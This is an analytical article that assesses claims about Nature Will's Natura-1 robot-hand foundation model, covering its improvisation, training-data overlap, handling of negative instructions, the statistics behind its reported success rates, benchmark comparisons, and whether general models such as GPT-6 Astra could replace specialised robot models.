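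Generalist gives better examples of improvisation. It fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave the robot other tools. The robot swept the block with a banana, using much the same movement as with a brush. With a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl, which is at least a new combination of skills, although the goal was the one it had trained for. In another case, a Lego brick stuck to the robot's fingertips and it pulled the brick off with its other hand.

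Generalist AI had reported improvised recoveries in GEN-1 before Nature Will announced them in Natura-1. Press accounts don't describe Natura-1's recoveries in enough detail to compare them with those involving the banana or the dustpan.

Natura-1 also has two fairly ordinary ways to learn how to recover from mistakes. People often fumble and regrasp things, so the human recordings must contain many recoveries. The team also added error correction to the basic model, and if Natura-1's recoveries come from that version, calling them "emergent" is an overstatement.

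Generalist found that the model improvised better with less fine-tuning, presumably because it stayed closer to its broad pretraining. If this holds for Natura-1, longer robot training could make the hands more reliable at standard tasks but worse at coping with surprises. Nature Will could test this by deliberately disrupting tasks, for example by covering the bowl with a sheet of paper, and counting how often versions with shorter and longer training cope. GEN-1.5 sometimes removed such a sheet, finished the job and put the sheet back.

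### Checking what the model had already seen

Ai and colleagues concede that with so much training data it is hard to establish which tasks are truly unseen. They didn't deliberately collect data for their new tasks, but a related skill may appear in the data under a different label or as an incidental part of another task. As a precaution, they left out of training all the recordings the robot made during earlier tests of generalisation.

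After a lot of searching for the source of the air fryer skill, Physical Intelligence found two episodes from a home in which a robot closes an air fryer, and some data from DROID, an open-source collection recorded with a different robot arm. These episodes looked quite unlike what the robot did in the experiment. So the model's training included some air fryer data, but much less than a complete demonstration of cooking a sweet potato.

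Generalist made a similar check for the dustpan. It searched 1,891,392 scenes from its pretraining data for the closest match and found little resemblance. But it searched by language, so the results depended on how people described the scenes. If somebody used a dustpan to lift toys into a box and the description was "tidying the bedroom", the search could easily miss it.

Ai and colleagues argue that the question has little practical importance, because a user whose robot does a job when asked gains the same thing whether the behaviour is entirely new or a mixture of familiar parts. That is true of jobs the robot has already done, but overlap with its training still matters for predicting whether it can do the next one. A model that depends on close examples will do well at common tasks and fail at rare ones, so a customer with an unusual job needs to know whether the model depends on them.

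Press accounts do not report that Nature Will checked its zero-shot tasks against the million hours of recordings, although the technical report may cover this. The company could search the recordings for the clips closest to each task, by hand movement as well as by description, and publish them beside its own videos. A more decisive method would be to remove every recording of one activity, such as whisking, train a small version of the model on the rest, and then instruct it to whisk. A cheaper test would be to design a new kind of latch after collection had finished. The recordings could not include anyone opening that latch, though they would include people opening many others.

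### When the robot misses the word "except"

A parent might tell a robot, "Put everything except the knife in the toy box." Mistaking a toy car for a toy lorry would do no harm, but if the robot missed the word "except", it would put the knife in with the toys. People often use negative conditions like this for things that could hurt somebody or break, such as a hot pan or a glass of water beside a laptop.

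Conditions such as "without touching the knife" are probably hard to learn from human video. Most clips whose labels mention a knife, such as "cut the onion with the knife", show a hand on one. People seldom record themselves leaving a knife alone, and when they do, the label is unlikely to mention it. A model can therefore easily learn that the word "knife" means a hand should go to the knife. Training on text helps with the grammar, but the model still has to connect the grammar to what the fingers do.

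A test that gives partial credit can hide the mistake. If nine of the ten objects on the counter belong in the toy box and the robot puts in all ten, it could score 90%.

Some conditions also apply throughout a task. "Clear the stove without touching the pan" restricts every movement, and a robot making ten decisions a second makes 600 in a one-minute task. If each decision had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making a finger touch the pan, the robot would touch it in about 45% of attempts.

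Improvisation can make this worse, because the robot sometimes does things nobody asked for. Versions of GEN-1.5 that Generalist had fine-tuned only to put one block in a bowl sometimes went on to sort other blocks by colour. This is harmless with blocks, but it could be dangerous if the robot grouped a knife with other long objects.

Following instructions more closely doesn't solve every safety problem either. When Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to put the dishes in the rubbish, they counted obedience as success. That was right for their experiment, but a robot in a home should arguably ask first. A model that reliably obeys "except the knife" may just as reliably obey an instruction to hand the knife to a toddler, unless its developers have trained it to refuse.

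Press accounts of Natura-1 don't mention safety tests, limits on force or speed, or instructions that the model refuses. The technical report may describe some of these, and a force limit could sit outside the model, in the joint controllers. For example, the controllers could cap each fingertip at five newtons, even if the model's target position was far inside an object. That would help protect a person's hand from crushing, but it wouldn't prevent harmful actions that need little force, such as putting a knife in a toy box.

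Nature Will could test negative conditions fairly quickly by giving the robot the same objects with and without an exception in the instruction, and counting how often the hand touches the excluded object. If it never did so in 300 varied trials, the true rate would very probably be below 1%. At a minute per trial, this would take five hours.

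## The reported success rates

Nature Will tested Natura-1 on real robots in twelve assessments that it designed itself. They fall into three categories: dexterous manipulation, following instructions, and long-horizon tasks, which have many dependent steps. The basic model succeeded 53.4% of the time, according to LatePost. After the team added memory, error correction and other abilities, the figure rose to 59.1%.

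Natura-1 also had a large lead over two other models on all twelve assessments. LatePost reports that the lead was largest in dexterous manipulation, and says language-based models have a natural advantage in the other two groups of assessments. The text of its article doesn't give scores for the groups. The article also omits the number of trials and the scoring rules, though Nature Will's technical report may include them.

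The scoring rules could change the result a great deal. If the hands wrap a wonton but leave one corner open, one laboratory would call this a failure, and another might award 80% for the steps that went well. Pei notes that progress scores, which give partial credit, are more lenient than pass-or-fail ones. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to score ten models on real robots. The best, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, averaged 22.9 points out of 100 for progress but completed 12.8% of its attempts. It averaged 28 points at filling a pen holder without completing the task once. LatePost calls the Natura-1 figures success rates, so Nature Will probably counted only completed tasks.

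Pei also warns that nobody can reconstruct missing trial counts from a headline score, but some counts can be ruled out. Twelve assessments with ten pass-or-fail trials each would make 120 trials. Sixty-four successes would give 53.3% and 65 would give 54.2%, so no result rounds to 53.4%. Twenty, 30 or 50 trials per assessment can't produce 53.4% either. Nature Will may have run different numbers of trials in different assessments, weighted the assessments unequally, or given partial credit after all.

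### How small failures add up

A success rate of 53.4% is compatible with fairly competent individual movements. If a task has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ.

If each of six steps succeeds 90% of the time, all six succeed about 53% of the time (0.9⁶), which is almost exactly the basic model's score. A score of 59.1% requires each step to succeed 91.6% of the time, so memory and error correction may have improved the average step by only about 1.5 percentage points. A score of 99% would require each step to succeed 99.8% of the time.

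In real tasks, some steps are harder than others. A six-step task would succeed about half the time if every step failed one time in ten, but also if five steps almost always worked and one failed nearly half the time. The developers might fix a single bad step with a few hours of extra training data, whereas a one-in-ten failure rate at every step probably calls for a better model. Results for each step would show which problem Natura-1 has.

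Error correction could do much more than it seems to have done here. If the robot noticed every failed step and could retry it once with the same 90% chance of success, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole task 94%. In the six-step example, a rise from 53.4% to 59.1% is what one would expect if the robot got a second try at only about one failed step in six. Some failures, such as a torn wonton wrapper or tea poured on the table, don't allow a second try. The robot may also not notice a failure.

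### Whether the improvement is real

The gain from the added abilities is 5.7 percentage points, which could easily be luck if Nature Will ran few trials. Statisticians usually ask for a difference so large that chance alone would produce it less than one time in 20, the 95% level. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ that differ by d, the number of independent trials each version needs is roughly

n = 1.96² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d².

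With success rates of 53.4% and 59.1%, each version would need about 580 trials for the 95% margin of error on the difference to be as small as the 5.7-point gain. With only 120 trials each, the margin would be about 12.5 points either way, more than twice the gain.

A test with 580 trials per version has only about an even chance of detecting a true gain of exactly 5.7 points, because luck will make the measured gain smaller about half the time. An 80% chance would require about 1,200 trials per version. Trials also provide less information when they aren't independent. For example, fifty attempts with the same teapot on the same table tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons.

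The team could reduce the number of trials needed by starting both versions from exactly the same arrangement of objects and comparing the results pair by pair. If the two versions got different results in only a fifth of the pairs, about 240 pairs would be enough. It is quite plausible that memory and error correction help a robot with long tasks, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

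### The comparison with π0.5 and GPT-6 Astra

Nature Will also ran the same test on π0.5, an open robot model from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model. Neither produced a scorable result with dexterous hands, so the team also tried them with grippers.

| Model | With dexterous hands | With grippers |
|---|---|---|
| Natura-1, basic | 53.4% | not reported |
| Natura-1 with memory, error correction and other abilities | 59.1% | not reported |
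| π0.5 | no scorable result | 13.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | no scorable result | 16.7% |

The gap between 53.4% and 16.7% is too large to be due to chance, since thirty trials per model would be enough to separate them. The order of the two lower-scoring models could be due to chance, because separating 13.5% from 16.7% would take about 960 trials each. The comparison is limited because Natura-1 and its rivals have no scores on the same hardware.

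The missing results with hands aren't surprising, at least for π0.5. Controlling two 20-joint hands takes 40 numbers, not counting the arms, and π0.5 can output only 32 at a time. It also failed at nearly everything with the 22-joint hands in *FACT*.

LatePost doesn't report whether Nature Will trained π0.5 on any data from its own robots. Natura-1 had a round of post-training on robot data. If π0.5 had no such training, the robot and cameras were new to it, and its score is weak evidence of how well it would work after a customer fine-tuned it for a few hours. GPT-6 Astra's score would depend heavily on the software that turned the model's answers into movements, which LatePost doesn't describe.

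The grippers may also have limited the scores however well the models used them, especially if Nature Will chose the tasks to show what fingers can do. An expert could test this by steering the grippers through all twelve assessments. If the expert managed only 40%, a score of 16.7% would be much more impressive. Chen and colleagues ran this check on their own test. Their expert operators completed all 18 real-world tasks every time, so the robot arms don't explain the models' failures. Having a person steer Nature Will's dexterous hands could also show how many of Natura-1's failures come from the hardware.

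A company that designs its own test has an advantage even if it is honest, because it naturally tests what it has been working on. LatePost reports that the team used evaluations to improve each of its models, which is sensible. But if those evaluations included some of the twelve final assessments, the team was partly fitting Natura-1 to the test.

The comparison also left out the strongest competitors. According to LatePost, Nature Will couldn't test Physical Intelligence's π0.7, Figure's Helix-02, Generalist's GEN-1.5 or Dyna's DYNA-2 because none was openly available. Physical Intelligence now has a test version of its API, so a more up-to-date comparison may soon be possible.

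LatePost concludes that the results illustrate Natura-1's strengths and shouldn't be read as an industry ranking. The team replies that scores are among the least important things about the model, which is an early version with plenty of room to improve. That position is reasonable for researchers who care mostly about whether the approach scales, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to buy a robot.

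Still, if the figures are accurate, the comparison shows that Natura-1 could use many-jointed hands for a range of tasks at which two well-known models mostly failed with the same hands. π0.5 was also a stronger baseline than its age suggests, since it came first among the ten models that Chen and colleagues tested on real robots in the summer of 2026. It scored 12.8% there, close to the 13.5% that Nature Will reports. The tasks were different, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it gives some reason to think that Nature Will didn't handicap π0.5 badly.

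### How GEN-1 reached 99%

Generalist reports an average success rate of 99% for GEN-1, which it announced six months before Natura-1. Each of the results took about an hour of robot data. The company compared GEN-1 with its predecessor, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

| Task | GEN-1 | GEN-0 | GEN-0 without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 99% | 50% | 2% |
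| Folding boxes | 99% | 81% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 99% | 62% | 42% |
| Average | 99% | 64% | 19% |

Generalist also published long runs without human intervention. The robots folded T-shirts 86 times in a row, packed phones more than 100 times, and packed blocks more than 1,800 times. They folded boxes and serviced robot vacuums about 200 times each.

Such runs are much better evidence of reliability than a single good take. As a rule of thumb, if a robot succeeds n times without a failure, its true failure rate is very probably below 3/n. That is 1.5% for 200 successes and less than 0.2% for 1,800. A robot with a 99% success rate would complete 200 attempts in a row only about 13% of the time, and 1,800 practically never. The block-packing system must therefore be considerably more reliable than 99%, at least in the conditions of the video. These estimates assume that Generalist didn't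 pick the best stretch from a much longer recording.

The reported success rates come from different tests, so they don't show that GEN-1 is 40 points better than Natura-1. Generalist describes its tasks as simple, and it trained GEN-1 on each of them. It also acknowledges that some of the tasks it attempted didn't reach 99%, so its average describes the tasks that went well. Nature Will's test includes long-horizon tasks and may include some that Natura-1 wasn't trained on.

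Success rates depend heavily on the test, as Generalist's own figures show. Its newer model, GEN-1.5, succeeded 59% of the time when it had seen one demonstration of each task, but this doesn't mean Generalist's models had gotten worse. DYNA-2's average of 53% on real robots also isn't comparable with Natura-1's 53.4%.

Time limits can also affect success rates. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0. GEN-0 would usually fail a test with a 20-second limit, but both models could do well if the limit were a minute. LatePost doesn't report the time limits in Nature Will's test.

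### One model, many scores

A model's success rate can vary widely within a single test, depending on the robot and the task. Chen and colleagues ran π0.5 on three types of two-armed robot, with six tasks for each. It succeeded 21.7% of the time on one type and 3.3% on another. It stacked bowls in six attempts out of ten and stood bottles upright in five, but failed all ten attempts at hanging up mugs and all ten at plugging in a charger. Testing only the bowls and bottles would have given a success rate of 55%, slightly above Natura-1's basic score.

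Changes to the scene can lower the scores too. Chen and colleagues also tested 30 models in simulation, where they could change the lighting, the background and the objects, and add up to 25 pieces of clutter. On the 12 tasks they used for this, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the highest progress score in the standard scene, 22.0 points, but it fell to 1.6 in the changed scenes. π0.5 fell from 20.9 to 5.8, which put it ahead of Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA.

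Success rates on unfamiliar tasks vary even more between tests. Eight of the simulated tasks combined familiar skills with goals that weren't in the training data. None of the 30 models succeeded at these more than 1.7% of the time, while human experts succeeded about 80% of the time. Physical Intelligence had reported 60–80% for π0.7 on unseen tasks in its own tests. π0.7 may well be much better than the models in the simulation, but nobody could work out how much better from these figures.

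Older benchmarks can also be so easy that good models all score near 100%, and the scores no longer show which is better. Jiqizhixin's report *GPT-6-Astra具身能力遭大考！传统基准拿满分，真机频碰壁* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra getting full marks on traditional tests of robot skills but often running into trouble on real robots.

### Tests that several developers share

LatePost attributes the limits of Nature Will's comparison partly to the lack of a credible independent benchmark. Several serious attempts at one existed by late 2026, although most weren't designed for robot hands.

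RoboDojo is one of the most carefully run benchmarks. Its real-world part has 18 tasks, such as capping a pen, taking Lego apart and packing a backpack. Developers get 100 demonstrations of each task to train on, and every model then has ten attempts. Before each attempt, the operator lays a transparent picture of the intended starting layout over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. Three people score the recordings independently, under a double-blind protocol. The organisers publish the videos, and developers can appeal against a score.

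RoboDojo's organisers also test models on hidden layouts, which guards against developers tuning a model to the public ones. A non-profit foundation maintains the leaderboard, and companies can't fund or run the official tests.

Even so, 180 attempts per model is a small sample. π0.5 succeeded in 23 and the runner-up, InternVLA-A1, in 13, a difference that just misses statistical significance at the usual 95% level. The test can't reliably rank similar models, though it can separate good models from very poor ones.

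The figures also go out of date quickly. In simulation, the best average progress score in early July was 13.1 points out of 100. By late October, a Tsinghua team led by Li Yiming had reported 57.1 for RoboDoctor, a system that adds an AI agent to a robot model to diagnose and correct its mistakes. The claim appears in a release from the developers, Jiqizhixin's *RoboTwin第一、RoboDojo领跑* (2026) ("First on RoboTwin, leading on RoboDojo"). The simulation has 54 tasks in the release but had 42 in July, so the two averages may not be calculated in the same way, though the improvement is probably far too large for that to explain all of it. The improvement also suggests that error correction can bring a much larger gain than the one Nature Will reports, but the release doesn't make clear how much of the score comes from the underlying robot model.

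*RoboArena* (2025) ranks models by comparing them in pairs, without a fixed set of tasks. Evaluators at a network of sites try two models on a task and judge which did better, and the organisers combine these preferences into a ranking. The project began with seven models and more than 600 pairwise trials. *RoboArena* found that this method ranked the models more accurately than conventional centralised tests.

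A common way to build a ranking from such comparisons is to give every model a strength, so that model A beats model B with probability

a / (a + b).

If model A wins three quarters of its comparisons with model B, its strength is three times B's, but this doesn't measure how often either model finishes a task. A could win most comparisons by nearly completing tasks that B can barely start. Pairwise tests are good for choosing between models, but a factory manager would still need to know the success rate.

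The robotics infrastructure company XDOF runs Ember-0, a test of 16 tasks for two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. People label the individual steps, missed grasps and collisions. According to QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of the results, GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%. This is not far from the 16.7% that Nature Will measured, which makes Nature Will's figure more believable. About two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier valid attempts.

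Nature Will's comparison with OpenAI was therefore out of date within six weeks. XDOF expects that models may soon do so well on Ember-0 that the test stops being useful.

XDOF can complete all 480 Ember-0 attempts in a day by running six workstations in parallel. At that pace, the 1,160 trials needed to compare the two versions of Natura-1 would take about two and a half days. Nature Will's longer tasks would take more time, but the test would probably still be practical.

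Press accounts of Natura-1 don't mention an entry in RoboDojo, RoboArena, Ember-0 or RoboChallenge, another test on real robots. The RoboDojo tables from July couldn't have included Natura-1, because Nature Will hadn't released anything by then.

Nature Will could take part in RoboDojo without releasing Natura-1, because developers can run a model on their own server and control the test robots over the internet. The larger obstacle is that the robots have grippers. Natura-1 would need additional training to use them, and the results would reveal little about how well it controls fingers. LatePost's complaint that there is no credible benchmark is therefore fairer for dexterous hands than for robots in general. Researchers are at least working on the problem, as Pei lists DexJoCo, DexVerse and HandsOn among the evaluation milestones of 2026.

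If Nature Will adapted the model to grippers, it could get a private RoboDojo score without releasing anything. To get a verified place on the public leaderboard, it would have to release the tested model and its code.

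## Whether it is the first, and whether it is general

The headline of Nature Will's press release calls Natura-1 the "First General Foundation Model for the Physical World". Whether that is true depends mostly on what the words mean, so even a verified place on a leaderboard wouldn't settle it.

The phrase "general foundation model for the physical world" began partly as a label for the design. LatePost reports that Nature Will chose it because the team regards Natura-1 as neither a VLA nor a WAM. Nature Will had just named the category, so it could easily be first in it. The headline of DoNews' launch notice uses the same label without "first".

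"Foundation model" is the least controversial part of the claim. Natura-1 fits the usual definition, although there is no sign yet that anyone outside the company has built on it.

### Earlier claims

Google has a good claim to have built a general robot model three years earlier. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Google researchers trained a vision-language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to make RT-2, the first VLA. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters, slightly more than Natura-1, and coped fairly well with unfamiliar situations. But it controlled a gripper rather than a hand, and even with four AI chips it could issue only one to three commands a second.

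The start-up Archetype AI aimed to model the physical world much more broadly. In October 2024 it published a paper on Newton, a model that uses raw sensor measurements to predict what a physical system will do next. Co-founder Ivan Poupyrev told VentureBeat that the company was asking whether it could build "a single AI model that generalizes across diverse physical phenomena". Newton predicted the chaotic motion of a pendulum without having trained on pendulums, and forecast a city's electricity use better than specialised systems did. The company wanted to use it for jobs that don't involve controlling a robot, such as predicting when machines need maintenance. A conference session listed in AI Infra Summit's *Building a Foundation for Physical AI's Understanding of the Physical World* (2026) was advertised as covering Newton's growing impact across industries.

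In April 2026 Generalist called GEN-1 the "first general-purpose AI model that crosses a new performance threshold", which it defined as "mastery of simple physical tasks". Later in the same announcement it called GEN-1 "the first general physical AI model to cross a key threshold", this time meaning commercial viability. Both claims allow for earlier general models that didn't reach the threshold. Generalist also referred to previous general robotics models that exceeded 90% success, though only with enormous teleoperation datasets. So six months before Natura-1, a company with every reason to claim priority accepted that general robot models already existed.

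The closest wording to Nature Will's came in June, when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented two models, Physis-v0.1 and RoboBrain Orca. Beijing Daily's *"北京队"推动AI迈向"物理觉醒"* ("The 'Beijing team' pushes AI towards a 'physical awakening'", 2026) calls Physis the world's first "general world base model" (通用世界基座模型). The academy's head, Wang Zhongyuan, told the newspaper that a world model is a base model for the physical world. The Chinese terms for "base model" and "foundation model" are near synonyms, so Nature Will's slogan, which came four months later, is almost the same as the one for Physis.

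Physis is meant to provide an understanding of physical rules that other models lack. Orca is an "embodied brain" built around predicting the next physical state. According to the newspaper, a robot with both could see that a cup is at the edge of a table, predict that it would break if it fell, and tell how the outcome would differ with the lid on. The article gives no test results for either model, and Wang said world models were still at an early stage.

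In August, Dyna Robotics called DYNA-2 the first robot foundation model pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person human video. LatePost counts at most three publicly documented models pretrained on that scale before Natura-1, so Natura-1 was second at best and possibly fourth.

Most of these developers can claim to be first because they qualify the claim. Nature Will's headline has no qualification, so it is the easiest of the claims to refute. RT-2 and GEN-1 came earlier if a model that uses grippers counts as general, and Newton came earlier if pendulums and power grids count as part of the physical world.

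### General over what

A model can be general across tasks, objects, robot bodies or kinds of physical problem, and it can be general in one of these ways without being general in the others. For example, a model might do hundreds of jobs but only with the robot arm it was trained on.

| General over | What press accounts report for Natura-1 | An example from another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Six trained tasks and a 29-minute video of untrained ones | π0.7 does some tasks that no robot in its training data had done |
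| Objects | Dough, liquids, granules, cardboard, a brush and a phone | GEN-1.5 uses a banana as a brush |
| Robot bodies | One type of hand, with 20 degrees of freedom | Dream-1 controls two-armed gripper robots it has never controlled before |
| Kinds of physical problem | Manipulation only | Newton predicts pendulums and electricity demand |

The case that Natura-1 is general is strongest for tasks and objects, and much weaker for robot bodies. Jiqizhixin and LatePost don't mention a second hand design, a complete humanoid, walking or navigation.

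Other companies have put more work into making their models run on different robot bodies. Dream Labs rents out Dream-1 from $3 an hour without first asking for demonstrations from the customer's robot. Generalist says GEN-1 now supports a broad range of end effectors, the tools or hands at the end of a robot arm. Robotics and Automation News reports that RLWRLD's "dexterity-first" model, RLDX-1, runs on a humanoid called Allex and two robot arms, the Franka Research 3 and OpenArm.

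Natura-1 may be more adaptable than the accounts suggest. Its pretraining data come from people, so most of what it learned isn't tied to one robot, and GEN-1 adapts to new robots from a similar starting point. But Nature Will then post-trained Natura-1 for a particular hand. The company could test the model's adaptability by repeating the post-training on a hand with, for example, 16 joints and different finger lengths, and running the same twelve assessments.

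The lack of walking matters less on a packing line, where items are brought to the robot, than in a home, where the hands have to be moved from room to room. A separate navigation system could do this, but then the combined system would be general, and Natura-1 would be one part of it.

Some developers use "general" for a far wider range of problems. Wang wants one base model that can direct a robot serving tea, predict what pedestrians will do for a self-driving car and help with drug research. The Chinese start-up XIRRA plans a shared model for robots, driving and eventually scientific computing, according to the technology outlet Zhidongxi in *华为大模型双子星联手造物理基模* ("Two leaders of Huawei's large-model work team up on a physical foundation model", 2026). XIRRA's best reported result so far, first place for trajectory accuracy in the video-quality track of a competition, falls far short of that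 plan.

Walrus, from the research group Polymathic AI, covers a different part of physics. *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes it as better at long-term predictions than earlier fluid mechanics models, and Walrus's developers used data from 19 physical scenarios. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 is closer to robotics. *NVIDIA at Actuate 2026* (Nvidia, 2026) describes it as combining physical reasoning, the generation of simulated worlds and robot actions. Natura-1, a model for two hands, is quite specialised by comparison.

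### What Nature Will could claim instead

The company's best defence is that "general" means something different for a hand with fingers. If earlier general models were limited to grippers, as its team argues, nobody had yet built one for the kind of hand that most tools and household objects are designed for.

Nature Will also told LatePost that work with dexterous hands strengthens the link between human experience and purposeful action, which it considers the core of general embodied intelligence. This is a reasonable argument for starting with hands. A model that could do nearly anything with them would cover much physical work, and people called early language models general though they handled only text.

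LatePost connects the company's outlook with *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argues that building human knowledge of a field into an AI system helps at first but later limits it, while sufficiently general methods keep improving. In this sense, "general" describes how Nature Will trains the model. Given suitable data, the same method might work for legs or wheels, but so might several rivals' methods.

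These arguments justify the ambition better than they justify the headline. Natura-1 still fails about two times in five on the company's own test, and "the physical world" covers much more than two robot hands can reach.

A narrower claim would be easier to defend. Natura-1 may be the first model that was pretrained on about a million hours of human activity and can follow new instructions with many-jointed hands without separate training for each task. DYNA-2 was pretrained on a similar number of hours but, like *EgoScale*, needed some adaptation for each task.

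Even this claim is tentative, because it relies on Nature Will's own video and tests, and LatePost's count allows for up to two models at the million-hour scale besides DYNA-2. RLWRLD could also dispute the part about dexterity, depending on how much task-specific training RLDX-1 needs.

### Kapoor's middle layer

Being first will matter less if specialised robot models are a passing stage. Ashish Kapoor of General Robotics divides robot intelligence into three layers. Koetsier places robot foundation models such as Natura-1 in the middle layer, and reports that Kapoor expects that layer may face disruption.

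Koetsier doesn't name the other two layers in the summary of his Forbes article. The top layer is presumably a general model that reasons about the task, and the bottom layer is presumably the robot with its motor controllers. For "put the mug on the table", the top layer would identify which mug the person means, the middle layer would produce the arm and finger movements, and the bottom layer would drive the motors. If a general model can produce the movements from the picture of the mug by itself, a separate middle layer isn't needed.

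At first, language models couldn't move robots themselves. In SayCan, a Google system from April 2022, a language model could break the job of cleaning a spill into steps such as getting a rag, but other software had to move the robot. Producing the movements turned out to be the bigger obstacle, Williams writes, and companies have since spent billions of dollars on specialised models for it.

GPT-6 Astra reopened the question in September 2026, about six weeks before Natura-1 launched. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presents the model mainly as one for computer use, programming, science and office work. Within days, an OpenAI employee used it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm that costs about $150.

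### How a general model moves an arm

Astra doesn't set the joint angles itself. According to Jiqizhixin's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* ("Is the OpenAI of robotics OpenAI itself?", 2026), it looks at the camera images and decides where the end of the arm should go. Conventional software then works out the joint angles, a calculation called inverse kinematics. For a flat arm with two links of equal length L, reaching the point (x, y) requires an elbow angle θ that satisfies

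cos θ = (x² + y² − 2L²) / 2L².

If both links are 30 centimetres long and the mug is 30 centimetres out and 30 centimetres up from the shoulder, the right-hand side is zero, so the elbow has to bend by 90 degrees. The model only has to supply the mug's position.

Seven numbers are enough for a gripper: three for position, three for orientation and one for the opening. A dexterous hand needs many more. The wrist's target pose doesn't determine how 20 finger joints should move, and inverse kinematics doesn't specify which finger should support the dough.

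The results with arms already vary widely. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The puzzle task needs precise contact, as do Nature Will's phone-film and wonton tasks.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several ways of controlling a real two-armed robot. On the harder of two object-selection tests, Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it controlled the robot from what it saw, compared with 30% for a conventional control system. When Astra had to choose from a list of preset motions with text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time, even on the easier test.

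General models have also beaten specialised ones in simulation. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises a Fortune report on an Nvidia study in which an agent running Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time on a manipulation benchmark, compared with 51.0% for the specialised robot models on the same leaderboard. The lead is large, but simulated contact is usually easier to handle than real contact, and the agent may have had more processing time.

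QbitAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first AI to tie a knot in a rope on XDOF's test, which uses real robot arms. Other tasks in the test, such as pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach, require some physical reasoning.

Researchers are now testing whether such models can also learn from practice. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a language model controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It practises each task five times and may keep only the notes and code it wrote, whereas a specialised model usually learns by changing its weights. The organisers then score it on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

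In November, OpenAI dissolved its robotics team and moved the researchers to divisions led by Mark Chen and Greg Brockman, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026). The decision seems to have been influenced by results like these. O'Shei interprets it as a bet that robotics is just another use for general models, though he also notes that the company was cutting capital costs before going public.

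### Whether fingers are beyond language

Nature Will's best argument against the idea that general models will take over is that words describe finger movements poorly. The company's head of model architecture told LatePost that people know these movements purely from experience, so language cannot capture this kind of intelligence.

Toropov's experiment supports part of this argument. Astra did badly when it had to choose movements by their descriptions, but well when it worked from images and specified the movements itself. Astra started from language but isn't limited to sentences, so the argument is weaker against general models than it first appears.

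There is little evidence about how Astra performs with dexterous hands. It got no scorable result with them in Nature Will's test. However, Jiqizhixin describes a simulation in which Dmytro Hrybov had Astra hold a pencil and draw using an arm with a five-fingered Shadow Hand. One simulated drawing is weak evidence about handling wontons, but it makes a strict version of the argument hard to defend.

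General models may mainly lack experience with fingers. If so, OpenAI or Google could collect a million hours of human activity and add it to their next model's training data. Nature Will's data would still be valuable, but a separate robot model might not be. Shuzhi Qianxian's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* ("The Astra shock wave and the robot industry's 50 days", 2026) predicts that suppliers of hardware and data will benefit more from the change than companies that build robot models. It also reports that investors have started asking whether a general model could replace the companies they fund.

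### Eighteen seconds for a decision

For now, speed is a stronger reason to keep the middle layer than any argument about language. Shuzhi Qianxian reports that Astra took 18.56 seconds to make a single decision, about 186 times as long as Natura-1's control cycle. Loading parts on a BMW production line must take at most 37 seconds, which is not quite enough time for two such decisions. Astra took four hours to put a pen in a holder, at a cost of $55.

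Toropov's runs were cheaper, at about $5 each, but still required adjustments for the delay. An attempt to have Astra directly control a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands a second lasted only five seconds.

If the delay halved every six months, Astra's successors would need almost four years to match Natura-1's delay of a tenth of a second. They may not have to, because a general model could plan a longer series of movements at once, or its developers could train a small, fast model to imitate the general one. Fast corrections during contact, which are a large part of what fingers do, would still be difficult.

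Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on board, so a robot would probably still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed. O'Shei cites MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake's point that companies working on factory floors collect data about those sites that general datasets can't reproduce. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, is more optimistic and thinks a single large model could both reason and act very well.

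The two kinds of model can also work together. Shuzhi Qianxian describes an experiment in which a VLA proposed movements and Astra checked them before the robot acted. Success rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without new training data. The percentages fit 7 and 31 successes in 120 trials, a difference that would be too large to explain by chance. In this arrangement the specialised model stays in the middle layer, and a model like Natura-1 could benefit from better general models.

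Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects a more abrupt change. He said in October that his biggest mistake was not believing in AI enough, and predicted that GPT-7 might solve embodied AI outright in 2027. Unitree is known mainly for its robot hardware, so it could do well whichever model controls the hands.
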